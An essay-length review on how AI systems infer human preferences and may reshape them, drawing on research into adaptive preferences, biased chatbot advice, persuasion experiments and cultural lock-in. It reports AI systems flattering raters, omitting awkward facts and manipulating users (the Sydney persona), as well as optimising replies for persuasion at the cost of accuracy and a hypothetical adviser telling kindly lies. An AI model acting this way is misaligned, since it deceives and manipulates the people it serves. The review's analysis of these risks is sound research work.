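*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, explains that choices show what people want only relative to the options and information they had. If researchers leave a factor out of their model, its effect can end up in the inferred reward. In this case, the system would mistake the second girl's fear of her family for a liking for home, and its predictions would look accurate until the penalty disappeared.

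Researchers can sometimes correct for a constraint. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, but Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what cars Danes would buy and trade at other tax rates. Economists can include a car tax in the price because the tax is public. They have no public record of what each family in the village would do to a daughter who stayed at school, so they can't correct for that threat in the same way.

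### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

All four girls follow the Boltzmann rule, and the system knows that they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without knowing how people turn wants into actions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together these produce her behaviour:

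$$\pi = p(R).$$

The observer sees a person's behaviour, $\pi$, and has to work out both their reward function, $R$, and the planner, $p$, that turns it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

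At least three explanations therefore fit a girl who goes home:

- she wants to be at home and acts to get what she wants;
- she wants to study and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants;
- she doesn't care either way and goes home automatically.

Watching her in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, because we can extend each one to fit whatever she does next. Removing the penalty distinguished the first two girls in the table only because the system already assumed both were pursuing what they wanted.

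*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two researchers, contrasts preferences with theories in physics. If two physical theories will always make the same predictions, an engineer can use either. But an AI system has to act on preferences, so it would help the girl leave school if it accepted the first explanation and keep her there if it accepted the second.

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both what a person wants and how she pursues it adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't rule out the girl who defeats her own wishes. The account of the automatic girl may even need a shorter program than a realistic account, which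 has to include every human bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are more complicated, and they support the claim with examples like this one.

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation. An AI system would need some too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a hurried choice is weaker evidence of what someone wants than one made after long thought.

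That seems a good answer to the stranger explanations, since a girl who always defeats her own wishes isn't choosing sensibly. It is a much weaker answer for the four girls in the table, because each chooses sensibly given what she wants and expects. The girl who has adapted may even have thought about her future for years.

### What other evidence could help

Changing people's options can reveal a hidden penalty, as in the second girl's case, but each girl decides only once whether to leave school, so in practice a system would have to compare different girls. Suppose half the girls in a district are like the first girl and half are like the second. Before the change, 73 in 100 stay at home, and afterwards 50 in 100 do. A system that treated all the girls as having the same preferences would infer that they are indifferent between home and school, when none of them is. The comparison also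 works only if the penalty has really gone and the girls believe it has, and so does the test of whether a preference survives wider options.

A system might also watch people learn from experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the usual assumption that people already know how to get what they want. Their example is a viewer who tries several kinds of film before finding that she likes thrillers best. If an observer knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option is best for her, but no method guarantees that he will learn how much she values the rest. If she follows the Boltzmann rule and her estimates converge on the truth, he can learn how much she values each option from how often she picks it, once he fixes the total of the values.

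Both results assume that the viewer's true rewards stay the same while she learns about them, and that she can keep trying things. The schoolgirl can't alternate between marriage and school to learn which she prefers. If her preferences adapt to the life she ends up in, there is no fixed reward for the observer to find.

People's stated reasons can reveal more than their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that knows those reasons can better predict what they would think of new options. If a girl says she is staying at home because her mother is ill, the system also learns what might change her mind. But this assumes that she can speak freely and knows her own reasons. A girl who falsifies her preference may also give a false reason, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their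 own values differently depending on something as trivial as the order of the questions.

The first and third girls make identical choices in every column of the table, but a system might be able to tell them apart by their life histories. If the third girl wanted to be a teacher until she was nine, and stopped mentioning it after her family punished her sister for staying at school, her preference for home probably adapted. Yet plenty of nine-year-olds give up an ambition because they find something they like better. The system would still need an assumption about which changes are adaptation and which are just growing up, and philosophers disagree about that. It would also need a detailed record of a child's life, which creates a privacy risk because her uncle might want to read it.

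### Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences

Even if a system could infer a person's preferences perfectly, it might be wrong to act on them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes three objections to AI that acts on the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, for reasons such as addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And, as Sen argued, people who have had few opportunities may have adapted to wanting less. Gabriel concludes that an AI system that relied on their choices could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

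Using informed preferences would filter out some preferences that harm the people who hold them, and excluding malicious preferences, as Harsanyi proposes, would remove some of the troubling preferences about other people. Gabriel points out that a system corrected in this way no longer relies on observation alone.

Adaptation is harder to correct for in a system that learns from choices, because the data don't mark which choices adaptation affected. The girl who adapted has the same record as one who always wanted to stay at home. Gabriel also notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people face. No girl in the village has ever been offered a government post, so the record can't show how many would turn one down.

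His objection doesn't mean that a system should ignore choices made under discrimination. The first girl made her choice in the same village as the others, but she would want to stay at home wherever she lived. If the system threw out the village's data as compromised, it would also lose the evidence of what she wants.

### Advice that depends on the user's sex

Researchers can test whether chatbots pass on social expectations by asking them the same question many times and changing only who seems to be asking. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots what salary an applicant for a job in Denver should request. They varied the applicant's field and seniority, and stated the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. They repeated each request 30 times.

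The models often recommended different salaries to different people, and in some cases substantially lower ones to women. Of 400 comparisons between two kinds of applicant, 111 showed a significant difference. If the researchers used the customary 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would have produced about 20. Only a tenth of the comparisons were between men and women, so the total is better evidence of discrimination in general than of discrimination by sex. The team also combined the characteristics with the highest average figures into one applicant and those with the lowest into another. The models recommended significantly more to the first, a "male Asian expatriate", than to the second, a "female Hispanic refugee", in 35 of 40 cases.

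Newer models also give different advice to men and women. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 requests to four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The candidates in these requests had identical qualifications, and only their first names and pronouns indicated their sex. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

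The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate, though none of the requests mentioned children or said what the candidate wanted. These rankings are mostly guesses about what the candidate wants, so they bear more directly on preferences than salary targets, which are partly guesses about what an employer will pay. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. For shares in the company, the odds were about 1.6 times as high for men as for women. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models tended to rank caregiver items higher for women and breadwinner items higher for men, with a correlation of 0.71.

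Born and colleagues argue that even if the models are right about the average woman, an average is a poor basis for advising someone who has said nothing about her preferences. They add that workplaces and expected caring duties have helped to shape that average. They cite research by Amen Jalal in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms differed less when the long-term cost in pay was clear. Some of the women may therefore have been choosing on a mistaken belief, like the fourth girl in the table. Others may resemble the second girl. If a woman asks for flexible hours because nobody else will collect the children, a model that learns from her request may treat that constraint as a preference.

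Models favour men in some tasks and women in others. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models recommended lower pay for women than for otherwise identical men, with some offering women about 89 cents for each dollar they offered men. But the same models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model with neutral instructions wrote career essays that leaned towards stereotypically male roles for both sexes. When the researchers gave it biased instructions, 93.5 per cent of its essays about women put them in stereotypically female occupations.

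Born and colleagues did not test whether anyone follows the advice, and they used American jobs, English prompts and stereotypically White names. They also could not tell whether the models' different treatment of men and women came from the text they were trained on, human feedback or something else. Comparing one model before and after its training on human feedback would show how much that stage contributes.

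## AI systems that change the preferences they act on

Born and colleagues measured what chatbots assume about the people they advise, but people may also come to match those assumptions. A woman who is repeatedly told to ask for flexible hours instead of shares may start to want flexible hours. If a system then learned from her later choices, they would appear to confirm its original assumption.

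### How a system can gain by changing people

A system that earns reward when people are satisfied can give them what they want, or it can change their preferences to match the way things already are. It can learn to change preferences without anyone programming it to, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned more reward, including any replies that happen to make people easier to please.

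Suppose the school scores its AI adviser by how satisfied pupils are at the end of each term. A girl who wants a government post faces years of exams and may be dissatisfied throughout, while one who wants what the village already offers can be satisfied by the end of term. The adviser scores better with pupils who want less, so a reply that makes a girl less ambitious can raise its score even if its designers hoped she would achieve a lot.

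An invented example illustrates the incentive. A video service shows a viewer either content A or content B for ten periods. By her present taste, A scores 0.6 per period and B scores 0.2. One period of B changes her taste so that B scores 0.9, while seeing only A leaves her taste unchanged.

| Taste used to judge | A for ten periods | B for ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3 |
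| Her original taste | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Her final taste | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |

A service that counts clicks records what the viewer likes at each moment, so it would get the most clicks by showing B. She would soon have no complaint, although by her original taste the result is a third as good as what she could have had.

The numbers don't show whether the service has wronged her. Most people would say it has educated her if B is string quartets, but got her hooked if B is videos of slot machines.

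### Carroll and colleagues' model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this problem into a general model. Russell, who had worried that machines might mold people's preferences, is one of the team. In the usual model, an AI system takes an action $a_t$ in a state of the world $s_t$, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add $\theta_t$, the person's state of mind at time $t$, which determines the reward function she judges by. An action can then change both the world and the person, with probability

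$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In the model, $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The model therefore treats a girl who has learned her true chances of a post the same way as one who has stopped wanting it.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, showing him conspiracy theories gives a positive total from the third period onwards. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, and they call such a case normatively ambiguous. A system that keeps track of $\theta$ can predict how Bob will change, but the prediction doesn't settle which reward function should be used to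 judge the result. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, as with the quartets.

To tell whether a system has influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that does best by that objective makes people's reward functions develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Doing nothing isn't neutral, though, because the schoolgirl's family and village will go on shaping what she wants if the adviser does nothing.

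Having a system plan only a short way ahead might seem safer. In the video example, A scores higher than B over two periods (1.2 to 1.1), but B scores higher over three (2.0 to 1.8). Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that adds up ratings as they come in will do best by influencing her, provided it plans far enough ahead.

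But a system that looks only one step ahead will keep writing misleading headlines because they earn clicks, even though readers later lose trust in the service. A system that considers later effects can learn to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring planning further ahead.

### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system. The table applies each to the video service, assuming the viewer would see A if the system did nothing.

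| Objective | Choice here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy her taste at each moment | B | Rewards giving people tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Satisfy her final taste | B | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| Satisfy her original taste | A | Can hold her to preferences she would have outgrown |
| Satisfy the tastes she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping her improve on those tastes |
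| Satisfy her taste at each moment, without influencing it | A | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Satisfy her taste now and ignore the future | A | Misses later harm, as with misleading headlines |
| Satisfy one taste that the designers pick | Depends on the taste | Somebody has to decide which taste is correct |
| Do at least as well as inaction by every taste she could have | A | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

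Recommenders trained on clicks tend to serve the preferences people have when they click. Chatbots trained on human feedback tend more toward serving the preferences people have after reading an answer, because people rate it then, when it may already have influenced them. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

A system that goes by someone's original preferences can also be led to change that person, even though this approach seems to remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI system that serves this ambition motivates him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the system keeps urging him on because his earlier self would have approved. If the adviser treated the schoolgirl's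 present wish to marry in the same way, it would help her marry at sixteen and then talk her out of any regrets.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist, but they are cautiously optimistic because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wants are changing. They use deliberately simple examples and assume that the system knows exactly how people's reward functions change. The examples show that each objective can go wrong, but the researchers have no data on how often real systems change what people want.

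### How far conversation moves opinions

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

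Giving the models personal information about the people they were talking to made little difference, on average less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Emphasising facts and evidence in their instructions had a larger effect. Models given these instructions moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they were just told to be persuasive. But some of the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use more facts. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

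One part of the study created an incentive like the one that worries Carroll and colleagues. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small model that anyone can download moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Across the downloadable models, the method also slightly increased the share of inaccurate claims. The researchers rewarded persuasion on purpose, but the same kind of training could produce it unintentionally when a developer rewards approval or clicks, if persuading people brings more of either.

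*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI systems with human persuaders. The systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online did, and 5.6 points further than the most successful contestants in a persuasion tournament. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

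The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed. An AI system wrote about 294 words per reply almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the systems write as slowly and as briefly as debaters, the systems did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when a partner had told them something false.

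These results are consistent with the view that AI can persuade people without manipulating them. If a chatbot accurately tells a voter what a policy costs and she changes her mind, her new opinion is better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such conversations could leave people knowing more, depending on how accurate the AI is and what those people would have heard otherwise. But a voter who can't tell true claims from false ones has to rely on whoever built the system.

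### Writing suggestions that change the writer

People in those experiments knew that their partner was arguing for something. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a less obvious influence in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, people wrote about a social issue with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had biased its suggestions towards one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed attitudes closer to the side its suggestions favoured.

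Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. Scientific American reports that warning participants about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, didn't reduce the effect.

A person who accepts a suggestion puts her name to an argument for the view the assistant promotes. People sometimes infer what they think from what they have done, which may be why the warnings failed. *Constructive Alignment* describes research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference had been weak or uncertain. If that applies here, the schoolgirl would be easy to influence because she has never thought much about government posts. A school assistant that helped her write an essay on her future could settle her view before she had formed one herself. But the survey came straight after the writing, so it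 can't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

### What users approve of

Experiments can show how a biased or persuasive model affects people, but not how often similar effects occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. An automated tool classified the conversations without showing the researchers any user's messages.

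The researchers count a conversation as disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Since they couldn't see people's values or what people did next, they mostly rated each conversation's potential to do this. The most common severe problem was the potential for severely distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have up to a thousand of these daily.

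The problems were more common when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. Some people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages almost word for word, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Some later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

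Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. So a developer who trains on users' approval may strengthen behaviour that some users later regret, as one would expect from Carroll and colleagues' analysis.

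The ratings could have an innocent explanation, since people in difficulty may be grateful for definite advice, and Sharma and colleagues accept that many people may want to defer to someone. A man who asks Claude to write his love letters today might have copied them from a book a century ago. Disempowerment potential also rose in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the models had changed or different people had started sending feedback.

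Their definition also depends on knowing which value judgements are a person's own. Frankfurt would say that if a woman is content to take Claude's advice on whom to marry, the resulting preference is her own. Oshana would ask how much power Claude, or Anthropic, now has over her life.

### Passing opinions and lasting preferences

Most of these conversations' effect on opinions fades. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the follow-up to the 2026 study, 2,782 people answered again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

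The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main experiments. But 1.9 points is a large effect to remain after a single chat of about fourteen minutes with a stranger. Because the effect lasted for months, it is also less likely that people had just said what the researchers wanted to hear.

Behaviour seems to have changed only briefly. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the same people received a new bonus four and a half months later, the researchers couldn't detect either effect.

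Nobody knows how repeated conversations with a chatbot would change a person's opinion. If one conversation a year shifted her opinion permanently by 1.9 points, and these shifts added up, it would move 19 points in ten years. If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last one, her opinion would still be 1.9 points from where it began. Both patterns fit the evidence so far, and people who use chatbots talk to them far more than once a year.

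Opinions about policy also differ from preferences about how to live. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values, which tend to persist longest. The persuasion experiments measured views on particular policies, which people can change without changing their values. For instance, a voter who comes to support a new tax may have learned more about its effects and still want the same kind of society.

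The effect of the Turkish course in patience lasted almost three years. Children practised repeatedly with teachers they knew, and that may be what it takes to change something deeper. A companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening is more like that course than a single political chat is. So are the long exchanges about relationships that Sharma and colleagues describe, but their data came from separate conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's preferences over the years.

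### Developers and states as elites

When a party leader endorses a policy, voters know who is speaking and rivals can answer, but a chatbot's developer influences people through private conversations that its critics never hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that developers could gain power even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, because a developer can decide which positions its system argues for. The researchers also say that power could spread if skilled persuasion becomes cheap, because a small charity might then compete with a rich corporation.

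Developers' views may already affect what models produce. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues had a range of models describe prominent political figures in English and Chinese, and compared how favourable the descriptions were. The same model's assessments differed between the two languages. Assessments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts also differed between Western and non-Western models, and the Western models differed from one another. This doesn't show that anyone planned the differences, since developers in different countries train models on different texts as well as with different instructions.

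A government can influence the texts used to train AI models without owning an AI company. In *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found material from Chinese state-coordinated media in a dataset that developers use for training. When they trained a model further on such material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's institutions when the question was in Chinese. This evidence suggests that a ministry that once had to rewrite a textbook to influence pupils could reach some of them through a chatbot made abroad.

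Neither study measured whether users adopted the models' views. The writing-assistant experiments suggest that they might, but the researchers chose the bias and made sure the assistants showed it. Finding out how much influence developers and states have in practice would take an experiment that measures whether users' views change over several months of normal use of commercial models, with the biases those models actually have.

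Lukes thought people could exercise power without intending to, as long as they could have found out what they were doing. Developers can check their model for bias by asking it the same question in two languages, as Buyl and colleagues did, or by varying the user's sex, as Born and colleagues did. A developer who finds a bias this way and leaves it in place can't plead ignorance, as the early cigarette companies could. But if the model has helped to shape what users want, asking them won't settle whether the bias goes against their interests.

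### Cultural change that hides itself

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles in each. It also holds that one can judge cultures by their effects on human welfare. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) thinks that losing influence over culture is the most dangerous of the three because the loss itself keeps people from noticing it. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But they judge a culture by standards they learned from it, so if AI changes those standards along with the culture, they may feel only that they are getting what they want.

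Sahoo describes three ways AI might take over. It can produce the stories, images and music that people would otherwise make, choose which of them people see, and replace the friends, teachers and therapists who help people work out what they value. Harmful customs used to be weakly limited, because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. A sect that forbids children, for example, must keep recruiting or die out. An AI system could keep spreading an idea that harms people, because the system doesn't depend on their welfare in the same way.

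Sahoo's main illustration is Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the articles were likely to end up in the training data of later models. Researchers then found that they could easily get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. The case shows how a pattern of behaviour might pass from one model to another through published text, but not that Sydney changed anybody's preferences.

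*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a feedback loop between models and their users. Models learn people's beliefs and values from what people write and repeat them to users, who write the text that trains the next models. Qiu and colleagues argue that this could entrench the views of one period, including false ones, and make people's views less varied. They support the hypothesis with simulations and records of real chatbot use, in which what users wrote became less diverse after some new versions of GPT came out.

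Views can become less varied even if no model pushes them in any particular direction. Suppose two people's views are 40 points apart, and both talk to a model that always repeats the average view. If each conversation moves each of them 5 per cent of the way towards it, the gap after $n$ conversations is

$$40 \times 0.95^n.$$

After twenty conversations they are about 14 points apart. The average hasn't moved, so a survey that reported only averages would show no influence. In the schoolgirl's village, a model that repeated what most families think would leave her fewer people to copy who had lived differently. She might then never think of a life that a few of her neighbours would once have described to her.

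This calculation assumes that the effect of each conversation lasts, but most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded. If people drift back towards their old views between conversations, the gap will settle at some size instead of vanishing. The records of chatbot use are weak evidence too, because a new version can attract different users with different questions, and people don't type everything they think to a chatbot.

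The broader claim that humans are losing control of culture also faces objections. Sahoo offers no new data and treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested part of that claim by switching consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. They found no significant change in political polarisation. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, but the experiment is a reason not to treat the effect as proven.

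Competition may also limit how far AI makes people alike. Models from rival companies and countries give conflicting answers, as Buyl and colleagues found, and people still talk to their families. But if each group used only the model that suited it, competition would preserve the differences between groups while the members of each became more alike.

A deeper difficulty is that people can't tell a hidden change in their preferences from no change, so the theory could explain contentment as easily as complaint. Wolfinger had raised the same problem about earlier theories of hidden power. The objection would be decisive if people's feelings were the only evidence, but researchers can also compare people who have used a system with similar people who haven't, as they compared East Germans with West Germans. In the writing experiments, researchers measured shifts in participants' views that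 the participants themselves hadn't noticed.

Such comparisons need people whom the system hasn't influenced, who will become harder to find as more people use chatbots and read text that chatbots wrote. Researchers can partly make up for this with surveys from before chatbots became common and with experiments that randomly delay when a school or town adopts a new system. They can still use a delayed group to measure a system's effects over its first year or two, but they will have no comparison group once everybody has grown up with the system.

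## How an AI system could act on preferences that may not be a person's own

A school that installs an AI adviser can't wait ten years to find out how such systems change people, because the schoolgirl wants help with her leaving papers this week. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules the adviser could follow, which differ mainly in how far they let it question what she says she wants.

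### Doing what she asks

The simplest rule is for the adviser to defer to her present preference. It then drafts her withdrawal letter, tells her which form her father has to sign, and stops mentioning scholarships.

*Humanity Compatible* (Wright 2023) gives a reason to defer to the girl even if she is wrong. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows it would do him good. A system built on Russell's proposal might decide that he really wants the treatment and manipulate him into having it. Wright, following Kant, thinks the system should first respect his refusal and then help him with his fear. By the same reasoning, an adviser that thinks early marriage is bad for the girl could say so and offer help, but would treat the decision as hers. Part of Wright's objection, however, is that manipulating the patient treats him like a child refusing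 medicine, and this is a weaker objection when the person is a child.

An AI system that defers to people's preferences also needs a reason to start from the ones they already have. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* argues that someone who cares only about the amount of satisfaction has no reason in principle to feed a starving man rather than make him want to die. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every preference that the world doesn't satisfy and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the Amazon contains an even number of fish, everyone connected to the machine will long for that number to be even. Zinke answers the objection that most people would hate having their wants tampered with by saying that the machine could remove that preference first.

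Zinke considers a rule that would keep people out of the machine. Under this rule, we should satisfy existing preferences where we can and try to change them only where we can't, as when a teenager with a terrible voice wants to be a pop star. Zinke doubts that anyone can justify the rule by preference satisfaction alone. The reason to put existing preferences first seems to be that they are the person's own.

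That reason is weakest in the schoolgirl's case, because the village may have done slowly what the machine does at once. If the adviser defers to her because her preferences are her own, it needs grounds for thinking that they are. It could instead defer because satisfied preferences are good in themselves, but then it could not object to a village that teaches girls to want what they will get. There is still a practical case for deference. Advisers often misjudge whose preferences have adapted, so a rule that doesn't rely on their judgement may do less harm.

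### What she would want if she knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He meant what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Harsanyi's informed preferences correct only a person's information and reasoning, while Yudkowsky would also imagine improvements in her character and in the people around her.

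He intended this for humanity as a whole, but a school could try a version for one pupil. The adviser would act on its prediction of what the schoolgirl would want if she knew the true odds of getting a post, had friends who grew up elsewhere, and had reflected for years. It might then refuse to draft the letter. This approach could help her friend, who has the facts right but has only known women who married early. The developer wouldn't have to assume that an office is better than a household, because the adviser would rely on its prediction of what the friend herself would want after reflection.

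But nobody can interview the woman she would have become, and she might have become any of several different women. She might come to want to hold office if she spent those years of reflection among officials, or to want a household if she spent them among contented grandmothers, so whoever chose her company would determine much of the answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says it is far from clear how to put ideas of this kind into practice.

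Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position* that what people would want is still the only standard. If a system concluded that idealised people would approve of some kindly lies, it would tell them. The adviser might tell the girl that her chance of a post is 50 per cent when it is 5 per cent, reasoning that her wiser self would be grateful for the encouragement.

### The standards of a good adviser

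*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of with anyone's preferences. People already hold doctors and teachers to such standards. Under this proposal, a general assistant should not claim to be certain what a user wants. It should recognise that some choices are hard because the options can't be ranked, and help the user make them without pretending to know which option is best. It should look to the values behind a request, let those values change through exploration and reflection, and avoid manipulating the user. It should also respect other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

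An adviser of this kind would ask the schoolgirl what she hopes marriage will give her. If she said independence from her uncle, it could tell her about a scholarship that comes with a room in the capital. If she said children, it could tell her how other women had raised children while working. If she still wanted to leave after that, it could help with the papers. It would refuse if the uncle asked it to frighten her out of studying.

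This would change current practice less than it seems to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots' answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want it for themselves. So their ratings are already evidence about a standard, though developers call them preferences.

But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a careers adviser to negotiate the standard for it, and in the village that includes the uncle and the headman. If most villagers think that a good adviser prepares girls for marriage, the agreed standard may reflect that view. Kazeev and Phan make the general objection that when the people negotiating hold harmful values, the procedure can end up endorsing those values.

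Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial answer. They suggest giving more weight, and in some cases a veto, to the people whom a harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. Suppose 70 of 100 villagers want a rule that the adviser should not mention scholarships to girls, but the ten girls at the school can veto it. The veto would protect girls who want to study but are in a minority. If all ten had adapted, though, none of them would use it.

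### A floor beneath preferences

Kazeev and Phan distrust preferences more deeply, arguing that even coherent and locally accepted ones often keep societies poor, corrupt or unhappy. Their examples include *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job this way was common. Kazeev and Phan don't blame people for using connections, since it is a rational response to institutions that run on them. But they fear that an AI system that learned to treat the practice as normal would strengthen the institutions that made it necessary. Employers who expect jobs to go to relatives have little reason to advertise them openly, and they would have even less if an AI helped people write to relatives asking for jobs.

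Sen worried that a measure of satisfaction would hide deprivation, and Kazeev and Phan worry that acting on adapted preferences would prolong it. They propose making competence the system's objective, pursued only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI should adapt to its users in language, manners and the many disagreements in which neither side breaks these limits. They think people already aspire to such an AI when they reflect, even if they rate flattery more highly.

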